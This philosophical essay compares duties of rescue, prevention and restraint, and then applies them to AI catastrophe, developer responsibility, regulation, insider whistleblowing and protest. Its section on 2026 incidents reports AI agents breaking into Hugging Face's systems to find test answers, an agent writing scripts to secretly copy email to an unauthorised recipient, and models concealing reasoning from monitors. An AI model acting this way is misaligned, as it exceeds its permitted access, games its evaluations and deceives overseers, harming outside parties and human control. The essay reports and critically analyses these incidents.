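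There is good reason to treat skills and location differently. A skill takes a few hours to learn and goes wherever its owner goes, while a duty to be near people in danger could determine where she lived and how she spent her weekends. But Miller's claim is plausible only if no particular person will need her. Suppose a walker knows that a man will slip from the river path at six this evening and that nobody else will be there. If she takes the hill path to avoid him, she has done much the same as someone who sees a child drowning in a pond and walks on.

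A person who avoids rescues in general may also be treating other people unfairly. Sterri and Moen (2020), in *The ethics of emergencies*, compare emergency norms to an informal insurance scheme. If one in a hundred cars is stolen each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can each pay $100 to replace the stolen one. Similarly, people get help when they choke in a restaurant or catch a foot in a railway track, and they contribute by being willing to help others. A man who keeps away from rivers so that nobody can call on him, but expects strangers to stop if his own car leaves the road, benefits from the scheme without contributing to it. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine makes a similar point about sailors, who are all safer because they rescue one another, and argues that anyone who benefits from such a practice has a duty of justice to contribute a fair share.

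Viewing emergency norms as mutual insurance explains their form better than it explains why we must follow them. A small child drowning in a pond has contributed nothing to such a scheme, and a traveller who pulls someone from a river in a country he will never visit again cannot expect any return. Both victims still have a claim to help.

### Why emergencies have to be rare

A duty to rescue seems bearable partly because people rarely have to act on it. Schmidtz's *Islands in a Sea of Obligation* compares stopping at a traffic accident, where $100 of your money will save a victim, with answering a letter that asks for $100 to save someone from famine. It considers several reasons why a duty in the first case might not imply a duty in the second. One is that some duties help make a person's life meaningful, but she must reject others to keep it meaningful. Another is that institutions help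 determine what people should expect from one another.

Woollard takes into account how rarely a duty to aid arises. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reports her view that a resource belongs to a person only if she need not hand it over whenever somebody else needs it more. A car would not really be yours if you had to check each morning whether anyone had a better use for it before you drove to work. The same goes for your body. Saving a drowning child puts your body at the child's service only once, so you remain in charge of it. Woollard therefore thinks that we must accept substantial one-off sacrifices, even a broken arm, when we are personally involved in an emergency, and make smaller regular contributions to ongoing needs.

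She holds that being near the victims, being the only person who can help, and meeting the victims face to face are each normally enough to make someone personally involved. In *Rescue and Personal Involvement* (2020), Theron Pummer and Roger Crisp reply that her cases contain confounding factors, and that in cleaner cases none of the three seems sufficient. Her point about rarity can survive this criticism, because it concerns how much of a person's life other people's needs may take over, however the person learns of those needs.

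Philosophers disagree about how to limit what a person must sacrifice for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* considers a fixed lifetime cap, and objects that someone who had reached it could refuse to spend one more dollar to save a drowning child. It describes a better proposal, on which the benefit to others must be larger, relative to the cost, for each further sacrifice to be required. Sterri and Moen doubt that any running total of past sacrifices explains our judgements. They think that a man must divert a runaway trolley into his uninsured Bugatti, in which he has invested his life savings, to save a child, and that giving to a malaria charity does not excuse anyone from later saving a child from drowning in a pond. These cases are a problem for the cap, but less so for the second proposal, since saving a life is a benefit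 so large that it can justify requiring a sacrifice even from someone who has already made many.

When a danger is constant, the usual response is to leave rescue to professionals. This could mean that the duty to rescue has weakened or that it has shifted to others. Suppose the person who lives beside the treacherous beach has swum out to save someone every week for a year. In the fifty-third week she may surely rest, or at least ask why the task always falls to her. But the swimmer now in trouble stands to lose as much as the first one did. If her exhaustion only weakened the duty, he would have a weaker claim to help because 52 other people had already needed it. More plausibly, his claim is now against the people who have done nothing and the town, which could have hired a lifeguard after the first rescue.

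Daniel Koltonski goes further and thinks that her entitlement to live her own life does not limit her duty at all. In his view, a world with so much unmet need wrongs her by triggering a duty that dominates her life. This gives her a justified complaint, which a mere limit on her duty would not. His view also seems to require her to keep swimming out to rescue people, though most people would let her rest. On either view, someone has a duty to provide a lifeguard for the beach.

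Sterri and Moen's account could point the other way, because they say that constant and predictable needs, such as car washing, do not suit insurance. Everyone would claim for car washing, nobody would gain by pooling the cost, and people who had cover would grow careless about dirt. Weekly drownings are different, because a swimmer can't hire his own lifeguard the way he can wash his own car. Insurers also try to prevent claims by asking for locks and smoke alarms, and people who have agreed to rescue one another have a similar interest in fencing the pond.

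### When nobody else will help

Prevention nearly always involves many possible helpers, so what each one owes depends on how a shared duty divides. Miller holds that when several people are near a victim, the duty to rescue falls first on all of them together. They must then divide the task, by drawing straws or without discussion, as when two people take the oars and a third pushes off the boat. Once the division is fair, each has a duty of justice to do her part. If the others pick someone out of prejudice, justice does not require him to go. Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, similarly suggests that imperfect duties belong to groups, which would explain how helping in general can be necessary although no individual has to perform any particular act of help.

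In Miller's hardest case, five people are drowning and five others could each save one, but four of the five rescuers turn away. He thinks the fifth has no duty of justice to save the remaining four victims. She has a very strong reason to try, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but in his view nobody may force her, and she does not wrong those she leaves. Miller compares two unrelated people who borrow a car together and accidentally damage it. Each owes half the cost of the repair, and if one refuses to pay, the other still owes only half. He also describes a lifeguard who insists on finishing his sandwich while a bather struggles. A bystander who dives in can demand that the lifeguard compensate her for any losses, which shows that the rescue was the lifeguard's responsibility.

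The lifeguard case shows who should bear the burden in the end, but not that the bystander was permitted to stay on her towel. The law often lets a creditor recover a whole debt from any one of several debtors, who must then pursue the others for their shares. Miller says that people who happen to be on the same beach are not such a group, and he is right that they never agreed to be one. But a drowning man cannot pursue anyone, and Singer was right that idle onlookers do not make a passer-by any less obliged to save the child in the pond. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a smaller version of Miller's case, aimed at Liam Murphy's view that nobody need do more than her share would be if everyone complied. You and another person could save a life by giving $10 each, but he refuses. It is very hard to believe that you need not give the second $10 yourself.

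Miller partly concedes the point. He says he is unsure whether a third person who cannot swim may force the bystander into the water when the lifeguard will not move, and that there may be exceptions when helping is a very small burden and the benefit is very great. Most people accept a duty to rescue under those same conditions.

Miller's account is more useful before the emergency, because the group's first duty is to organise. Stephanie Collins has objected that strangers who have no way to make decisions together can't hold a duty to rescue, only a duty to form a group that could. This may excuse people on a beach who have two minutes to act. A town that expects a flood within fifty years has time to hold meetings, levy taxes and appoint an engineer, so it can't claim that nobody knew whose job it was. But having so much time also lets each resident expect the others to begin.

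A resident whose neighbours will not start building a sea wall has no duty to build it herself, since she can't do so alone and the few stones she could afford would keep out no water. But she should still press the council, vote, offer her share and, if she is the only person who has read the engineer's report, make sure that others read it. This last duty may be as strict as the duty to rescue.

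### Institutions and the rescue paradigm

Rulli and Millum give the same advice to doctors. They discuss malaria researchers in Mali who find that a participant has a severe heart defect, which no hospital in the country can treat. Flying her abroad may cost more than the researchers have a duty to spend. But the lack of heart surgery in Mali plausibly results from failures inside and outside the country, and the researchers can work with others to correct them. Rulli and Millum think weak institutions are a main reason the demands of rescue seem so great. For example, far fewer children need saving later where the state vaccinates them.

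Institutions also settle who must help whom. An individual with money to spare faces need all over the world, while a health service is responsible first for its own members. Rulli and Millum also imagine a scheme that would compensate the man who wrecks his sports car to save a child on the railway. Professionals take on heavier duties than other people. Firefighters must risk their lives, while doctors rarely have to, though they may have to give up time and resources. A lifeguard owes swimmers more than a passer-by does, but owes no more to people in a burning house. These duties rest on the history of each profession, an implicit contract with society and the individual's choice to join. They give a heart surgeon good reason to operate on her patient, up to some limit, even if spending the same money on sanitation would save more lives.

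The bioethicist Jeremy Garrett, in *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, thinks that medicine relies too much on rescue as a model. He argues that the "rescue paradigm" owes much of its power to a misleading picture of rescues as random, unanticipated and unavoidable events between two people, in which context does not matter. Parsi (2015), in *Rethinking the Rescue Paradigm*, an editorial on the article, finds the same picture behind ambulance services, emergency rooms and expensive drugs. Garrett's main example is genetic research. A genome scan may reveal a dangerous variant unrelated to the study, and some writers hold that researchers must regularly report such findings as a duty of rescue. But anyone who sequences thousands of genomes can expect to find such variants, so a research body can decide in advance what to look for, what to tell participants and who will pay.

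Garrett is right that a foreseeable need calls for a plan, but that doesn't make the need any less of an emergency when it comes. A hospital may know that ten people will have heart attacks this week, and each of them still has a strict claim to treatment. Planning lets the hospital meet these claims without asking nurses for heroics, and a hospital that could have planned and did not has failed all ten. Climate displacement raises the same issue on a larger scale. In *Expanding the Duty to Rescue to Climate Migration*, Hoffman, Zimmerman and colleagues note that weather events have displaced an average of twenty million people a year since 2008, and argue that the duty to rescue may here take the form of a duty to prepare.

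### A lifeboat crew or a sea wall

Suppose a coastal town has £20 million to spend on safety over the next fifty years, enough for a lifeboat crew or a sea wall but not both. The figures are invented. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a storm surge, so the town should expect one in fifty years. Without either measure, a surge would kill 40 of the 2,000 people in the lower town. The crew would save 15 of the 40, while the wall would hold back nine surges in ten. Apart from surges, 20 of the 200 people who fish or sail from the harbour would drown over the fifty years without the crew, which would save 15 of them.

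| Choice | Cost | Expected deaths in surges | Expected deaths at sea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Lifeboat crew | £20 million | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Sea wall | £20 million | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Both | £40 million | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Giving rescue priority over prevention does not give a councillor reason to choose the lifeboat over the wall, because nobody is in the water on the day of the vote. Hiring a crew is preparation, and like the wall it protects people whom nobody can yet name. The argument that Nadia should buy the rope does support hiring the crew, since the townspeople will have a duty to rescue their neighbours in a surge and cannot fulfil it without boats. But it does not justify choosing the lifeboat over the wall. If it were the whole truth about preparation, the town would have to choose boats even though the wall would save six more people, merely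 because the wall leaves fewer rescues to perform.

The sailors have a better argument. The crew would cut each sailor's risk of drowning over the fifty years from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, while the wall would cut each lower-town resident's risk from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Each sailor therefore gains more from the crew than each resident gains from the wall. This is the argument from concentrated risk, but a moderate version of it still favours the wall. If a chance of survival is worth its square root, as in the earlier illustration of Stefánsson's view, the wall wins by about 18 to 15. The sailors also choose to go to sea, though some have no other way to earn a living.

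The choice should depend on how many lives each option can be expected to save, not on whether it counts as rescue or prevention. If the yearly chance of a surge is 1 per cent rather than 2, the crew can be expected to save about 22 people and the wall 18, so the town should hire the crew. On the original figures, there is about a 36 per cent chance that no surge will come in fifty years, in which case the wall would save nobody while the crew would still rescue people every few years. This is a reason to expect voters to prefer the crew, but it gives the town no further reason to choose it, because the expected deaths already allow for the chance that no surge comes.

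Choosing the wall doesn't end the council's duties to the people it leaves at risk. Once the wall is built, a crew would save another 16 or 17 lives at about £1.2 million each. The council would have to ask whether it could afford that, or whether volunteers with a second-hand boat would do most of the crew's work for much less. If a surge comes over the wall, anyone in the harbour with a seaworthy boat and a reasonable chance of getting back must help, whatever the council decided.

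## Whether AI catastrophe calls for rescue, prevention or restraint

In an AI catastrophe, AI systems or the people using them would kill a very large part of humanity or permanently disempower it. Such a catastrophe may call for rescue, for prevention, or for restraint, which means not endangering other people in the first place. Unlike a storm surge, it would come from something that companies had chosen to build. The pond story has a drowning child and a passer-by, but nobody who pushed the child in. If someone had, the push would be his main wrong, and failing to pull her out would be a further one.

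In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways AI could cause disaster. People could use it for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, or developers could lose control of the systems. Either way, most victims would have had no part in building the technology.

### AI catastrophe beside the pond

The table sets AI catastrophe against the features of the pond, and divides urgency into the four things it can mean.

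| Feature of the pond | Does AI catastrophe have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Yes | Billions of people could die or lose all say over their future. |
| Harm that will strike very soon | Unknown | Nobody can date a catastrophe, and most dated forecasts concern the arrival of advanced AI. |
| Harm that is nearly certain without help | Disputed | Well-known estimates run from about one in ten to above 95 per cent, and some scholars doubt the whole scenario. |
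| Last chance to act | Perhaps soon | People could lose the power to correct AI systems long before those systems do great harm. |
| No time for anyone else to act | No | Companies, legislatures and courts can all still act. |
| Nearness | Yes, for everyone | Every possible helper lives among the possible victims. |
| Known victims | Yes, if everyone would die | The victims would be all the people alive, though nobody knows whether the event will happen. |
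| A definite act | For some people | A developer can decline to train a system, but a member of the public has no comparable act. |
| Sole ability to help | For very few people | Several companies build such systems, though one employee may be alone in knowing of a particular fault. |

The first row is the least controversial. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres describes a consensus that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Most of those who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed accept this too. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss, but a duty to avoid the catastrophe does not depend on the answer. Disempowerment is harder to compare with drowning, since people who had lost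 control of their societies might still live comfortably, but they would have no protection if the systems in charge later stopped looking after them.

### What the forecasts measure

Forecasts about AI estimate different things, though people often quote them side by side as if they answered the same question. Some estimate the chance of a catastrophe, some estimate that chance if somebody builds a certain kind of system, and others estimate when somebody will build it.

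Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that AI with aims unlike ours will cause an existential catastrophe (which need not mean extinction) in the next hundred years at about one in ten. Ord's figure covers the whole period, so it fits a disaster in five years as well as one in ninety. The danger depends on which systems exist, so there is no reason to assume the risk is the same every year. If it were, it would be about one in a thousand each year, a twentieth of the yearly chance of a surge in the coastal town.

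Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, puts the probability of annihilation above 95 per cent. He argued in 2023 that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances would most likely kill everyone. That claim is conditional and includes no prediction of when anyone will build such an AI. Amodei put the chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent in 2025, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against leading AI developers. Going "really, really badly" could include outcomes far short of extinction.

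The forecasts with dates are about capabilities, so they estimate when a catastrophe might become possible, not when one will happen. The same complaint cites a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that called it plausible for developers to reach artificial general intelligence by 2030. The complaint defines this as AI that at least matches human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers, or systems capable of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year, though they might not.

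Torres doubts that the danger is real. Torres thinks *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has little basis in reality, because each added detail makes a story more believable but less probable. This is a good reason to distrust any single scenario but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since a catastrophe could happen in many ways and is more probable than any one scenario.

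Nobody can therefore claim to know that the harm is imminent. But the dates still matter, because the last chance to avert a harm can come long before the harm. Suppose that in 2029 AI systems become able to prevent people from correcting them, and that the first great harm follows in 2045. The last chance to avert that harm would come sixteen years before it, as the last chance to seal Ines's dam came ten years before it would burst. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that no company has yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. But Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

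Ines knew when the water would return, but nobody knows the equivalent date for AI, and people might recognise it only after it had passed. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it does not justify every measure, since people could say the same of many speculative dangers. How much early action it justifies depends on how likely the catastrophe is and what that action would take from people.

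### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could solve cybersecurity exercises. Some of them looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July. OpenAI later called the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises.

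In September OpenAI disclosed six new incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) described investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

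These events show that agents already enter the systems of people who never agreed to take part, and that a developer may not notice for days. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For about a week in July, OpenAI arguably lost control of some of its own agents in this sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the agents also took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure.

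The incidents do not show that anyone's life is in danger now. The harm that OpenAI and the press have described consists mainly of break-ins and unauthorised access. The tens of thousands of events in the total are under investigation, and many may prove trivial. The agents in July were trying to get the answers to a test, which did not require any wish for power. That is only partly reassuring, because a system can do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal if it ignores the limits people set.

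The incidents resemble the crack in Ines's dam, which is evidence that the wall may fail, though nobody below is drowning. Acting on such evidence is prevention. If an AI agent were shutting down a hospital's equipment tonight, the patients would need rescue, and anyone who could stop the agent would have to do so at once.

### Known victims of an uncertain event

Vaccination prevents deaths that are almost certain to occur, though nobody can name the people who would die. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a perfect census could list the victims in advance, but nobody knows whether the catastrophe will happen.

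Someone who could have prevented everyone's death would lack the consolation of the donor in Hare's puzzle, because he could have saved each person who died. A developer might have that consolation if AI killed only part of humanity, for example because a terrorist used it to design a disease, since it would be unclear who would have lived if the developer had taken more care. But the developer would hardly be less to blame.

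Being on the list does not give anyone a stronger claim than an unnamed victim of measles has, just as having her name on the wall did not strengthen Marta's claim. A better ground for complaint is that other people are creating the risk.

### Why developers come first

Suppose a man drives through a village at twice the speed limit and hits nobody. He has still broken a duty not to expose the villagers to that risk, even if he gives half his income to hospitals. His fault is therefore different from a lack of beneficence. Beneficence allows him to choose which charities to support, but the duty not to impose this risk applies in every village he drives through.

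Developers of the most advanced AI are in the driver's position, and some of their leaders have described the risk themselves. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei writes that building AI too fast is "reckless". In their complaint, the nonprofits collect such statements to argue that the companies must stop. The complaint contains allegations rather than findings, but anyone who believes the executives will conclude that the companies owe the rest of us more than charity.

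The duty cannot forbid every risk, because anyone who drives creates one. An ambulance driver may slightly endanger pedestrians by speeding to a dying patient, but not if there is a one in four chance that she will kill everyone in the street. Amodei's 25 per cent covers the whole future of AI, including what rivals and governments do, so it does not measure the risk from any one company. Suppose, for illustration, that one company accounts for a hundredth of that danger and that one bad outcome in ten would kill everyone. The company's work would then give each person alive a one in 4,000 chance of dying, which amounts to about two million deaths on average.

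People may also accept a risk because they gain from it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On the ex ante view, such benefits could justify some risk, but they would have to justify it to everyone. A woman with a fatal illness might sensibly accept a considerable risk for an early cure, while a healthy child has much less to gain from speed and more years to lose. Moreover, the relevant alternative to having the benefits soon is having them some years later with less danger, rather than never having them.

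Most people also have not agreed to the risk, and they have no prospect of redress if things go wrong. Motorists carry insurance to compensate the people they injure, but if AI killed everyone, there would be nobody left to compensate. In a November 2026 filing with American regulators, quoted in the complaint, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

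Lack of intent no more excuses a company for what its agents did than it excuses a speeding driver who hits someone. California law already takes a similar position. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit that relies on a state provision barring defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Whatever the court decides, a developer that has seen its agents break into one outside company can no longer treat another break-in as a surprise.

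Misuse is a harder case because the terrorist who releases a disease is the one who kills. Many deontologists think that another person's free choice reduces the responsibility of whoever supplied the means. It does not remove that responsibility altogether. A chemist who sells poison to anyone breaks a duty before any customer uses it, and a developer who releases a system that can guide amateurs through making a weapon does much the same.

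Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that modern technology required a new categorical imperative. Torres reports it as a command to act so that the effects of one's actions do not destroy the future possibility of human life. Because the command applies to what an agent does, it binds those who build dangerous technology more directly than bystanders. It would forbid risking humanity's survival even if everyone now alive consented. The narrower duty not to endanger people without their consent is enough to condemn most such risks.

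### How to build, and whether to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. People should therefore ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

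Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed, and this makes the case for restraint stronger. If the danger from AI, unlike the danger from an asteroid, depends on developers' choices, they are answerable for the danger that their choices leave. Whether to build at all also remains an open question if no available method makes the risk small enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei has to believe such a method exists, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify racing towards superintelligence while setting an example of responsible conduct. Zvi grants that careless work makes things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doubts that the same will hold for much more powerful systems, for which there is no record of success.

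The companies' best-known defence is that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that abstaining would deprive people of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. A firm that stores explosives under a town might similarly say that a more careless rival would otherwise rent the cellar. This claim cannot justify the firm if it is merely an excuse, but if it is true and the firm's presence makes everyone in the town safer, each resident has a reason to want the firm there. The defence thus depends on whether a company reduces the total danger, which is difficult to show during a race. Zvi thinks that Anthropic's example leads others to copy its good practices but also to race to superintelligence.

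Every company can also give the same defence, and if each points to the others, all of them may go on creating a risk that each says it would rather avoid. A deontologist can still reply that each company must stop whatever the others do, just as a drunk driver may not keep driving just because other drunk drivers haven't stopped.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He accepted that commercial incentives push companies towards recklessness, but noted that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

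On 30 November the companies' leaders made further proposals, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Amodei proposed that Congress should require audits and independent evaluators and give officials the power to block training or release.

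*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report from Mynavi News, also describes what Amodei says Anthropic is doing without waiting for a law. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and its methods for making AI follow its developers' intentions. It will wait longer if those are not good enough by January. It is also testing a rule that requires it to wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require sixty to ninety days. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

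Of Anthropic's commitments, the promise to wait until its safeguards are adequate, however long that takes, best fits a duty of restraint. A surgeon whose instruments are not yet sterile must postpone the operation until they are, and a fixed delay of six weeks could be too long or too short. The weakness is that Anthropic itself will judge whether its improvements suffice, and it has a great deal to gain from deciding that they do. OpenAI's proposal also takes the right form, since it requires proof before each threshold, but it asks for limits that all the companies share. The need for coordination is a good reason to want a law, and coordination may make one company's restraint far more useful. But a company that considers its own next system too dangerous is not permitted to go ahead with it just because its rivals have not agreed to stop.

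Ya Libnan also reports an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules while small ones cannot. He may be right, and that is a reason to write different rules for different systems. But a company with a selfish motive for asking to be stopped can still be describing a real danger.

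### What governments owe

A government that lets companies build dangerous AI does not create the danger as the companies do, though it comes close if it funds the work or shields it from scrutiny. Still, its duty to protect people differs from a passer-by's duty of beneficence because it has taken on the task, as a lifeguard does. It collects taxes for this purpose, and because it forbids citizens to use force against people who endanger them, it cannot treat protecting its citizens as optional.

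This duty is preventive and strict, but legislators may choose how to meet it. They may prefer audits to licences, or a rule about training to a rule about release, but they must act if they believe the danger is grave. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new law, only a voluntary accord in which the companies promised to police themselves. An official who thinks the warnings are exaggerated is in a different position from one who believes them and waits, but he too must have investigated them.

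If rules that slow AI development delay a cure, patients will die who could have been saved, and a health minister has duties to them as well. Deontologists generally think that the state must protect people from being endangered by others before it secures new benefits for them. But they do not treat this priority as absolute, and a minor risk would not justify holding back a cure for cancer.

No government can prevent an AI catastrophe alone, because a company abroad could cause one. That is why the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed. Even without such a pact, a government would still have a duty to control the companies in its own territory.

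*Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits have sued under a California law against unfair competition. They say that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they do not understand. If a court agreed, the companies would have to stop because of their own conduct, and the judge would not need to treat anyone as a rescuer.

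### Insiders

An employee of an AI company may be able to do something specific that nobody else can. Sources told Axios that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or of giving misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Suppose a researcher, Leila, discovers such a fault in a model that her company will release on Friday. Only she has seen the test results, and her managers have not asked for them. Reporting the fault would take her an hour, and nobody else will know about it if she keeps quiet. She must report it for the same reason that the astronomer must report the asteroid.

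If her managers ignore her, she should tell the board, a regulator or, failing those, the public. A promise of confidentiality does not bind her to hide a danger to people's lives, just as it would not bind the contractor who knew that a bridge was unsafe. Even if twenty colleagues have seen the same results, she may not stay silent on the assumption that one of them will speak.

Whether Leila should resign is much less clear. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to stop training new models, and many believe the most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Leila might leave on principle, or she might stay because her replacement would report less. She has to judge which would help more, and the duty to help leaves her some latitude. But she also helps to build the systems. If she thinks a particular training run will probably cause a disaster, she must refuse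 to work on it, even if her refusal would not stop it. Otherwise she would be one of the people creating the risk.

### Bystanders and the plea of necessity

Most people neither build AI nor have inside knowledge of it. They can vote, write to legislators, support organisations they trust or march, and the duty of beneficence lets them choose which of these to do. They are like a resident who cannot build a sea wall by herself but should press the council to build one.

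Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, thought the danger justified more. On 22 February 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters. She sat in front of it with them. Police told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported at the start of the trial that her lawyer planned to plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The court had already quashed a subpoena for Altman to testify.

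The jury convicted her in June 2026 on four misdemeanour charges. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, said that the jurors had rejected the necessity defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict is not a ruling on whether AI catastrophe is imminent. The jurors may have thought the danger remote, or they may have thought it close but found that she had lawful ways to oppose it or that a chain on one door would not avert it. Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Her lawyer said he did so on free speech grounds, which are unrelated to imminence.

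Krueger had said before the trial that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". A person may use force against a gunman, so the plea would be strong if the comparison held. But someone with a gun to her head knows that the shot may come at any second, and she can stop it by seizing the gun. Kaufmyn could not know when the harm would come, and blocking an office door leaves the data centres running and the rival companies at work. Her case is weak more because nothing she could do would remove the danger than because the danger lay in the future. If she had been the only person able to reach a switch that would stop a system from killing people next year, the delay would hardly matter morally.

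Not all of her supporters defended the blockade itself. Russell testified for the defence, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports his opinion that it is more unreasonable to let private companies create substantial risks for private gain. This is a criticism of the developers and those who should control them, and someone can agree with it and still think that chaining the door was a mistake.

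Kaufmyn was sentenced to fourteen days and went to jail in August, expecting to serve seven. By then she and her fellow organisers had begun directing their protests at legislators instead of executives. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes her reason for demonstrating outside City Hall: "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

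## How strong a claim each person has to protection from catastrophe

A protester, a donor who funds safety research and a minister who drafts a law on AI may all want to prevent a catastrophe. None of them is building the technology, so their duty to other people is a duty to help, in this case by preventing harm. Contractualism seems well suited to measuring how strong that duty is, because it compares individual people's claims and does not let many weak claims add up to a strong one. On this theory, each person's claim to protection from extinction is often so weak that a donor ought to spend her money on something else.

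### Malaria nets and extinction

In Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author ask what you could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because you moved your money from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes bed nets, to preventing extinction. They doubt that you could easily satisfy her.

Fischer and his co-author begin with an example of Scanlon's. A technician in a television transmitter room is suffering very painful electric shocks, and you can free him only by cutting off the World Cup final for ten minutes. You should free him however many millions are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable. Fischer and his co-author extend this reasoning to risks. They take the ex ante view, on which a claim weakens as the chance of harm falls. Suppose Amy has an even chance of dying within the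 hour, each of 200 other people has one chance in a hundred, and you can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. The expected number of deaths is two if you help Amy and 0.5 if you help the others. They still think you should probably help Amy, because her claim is fifty times as strong as any other. They do not extend this conclusion to claims that differ only slightly in strength, and they allow that a thousand people who each have a 49 per cent chance of dying could outweigh Amy.

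Someone who buys bed nets cannot know which children would otherwise have died, so she slightly lowers the risk to each child in a large group. Helping to prevent extinction lowers everyone's risk, but usually by far less. Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity at one in a million, so even a perfect defence would lower each living person's risk by at most that much. The children therefore have the strongest claims to protection.

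The authors concede that AI may be different. If extinction is likely enough, and a donor can make a large enough difference, then even a contractualist should prefer preventing it to buying nets. In 2023 they doubted that most people thought these conditions were met. The incidents of 2026 may lead some people to think a catastrophe more likely, but they do not show how much difference a donor can make.

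Readers who commented on the post objected that the argument proves too much. One imagined that Mary will die of a rare disease unless somebody spends a billion dollars on a cure, or about $3 per American. Nobody's loss of $3 compares with a death, so contractualism seems to require every American to pay. A bed net also costs roughly $3, and a billion dollars' worth might save tens of thousands of lives. But each child who sleeps under one had only a small chance of dying, so no child's claim is nearly as strong as Mary's. If contractualists must fund nets before preventing extinction, it seems they must also fund Mary's cure before nets.

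Fischer replied that people have weaker claims to large amounts of money than to small ones. That is sensible but hard to explain without adding up benefits across people. The billion costs each taxpayer almost nothing, so the obvious reason to refuse it to Mary is the number of other people it could save. He also suggested that contractualists could add together risks of death, since one death is always comparable to another. This would restore the case for nets, but it would also allow adding up eight billion people's tiny risks of dying in an extinction.

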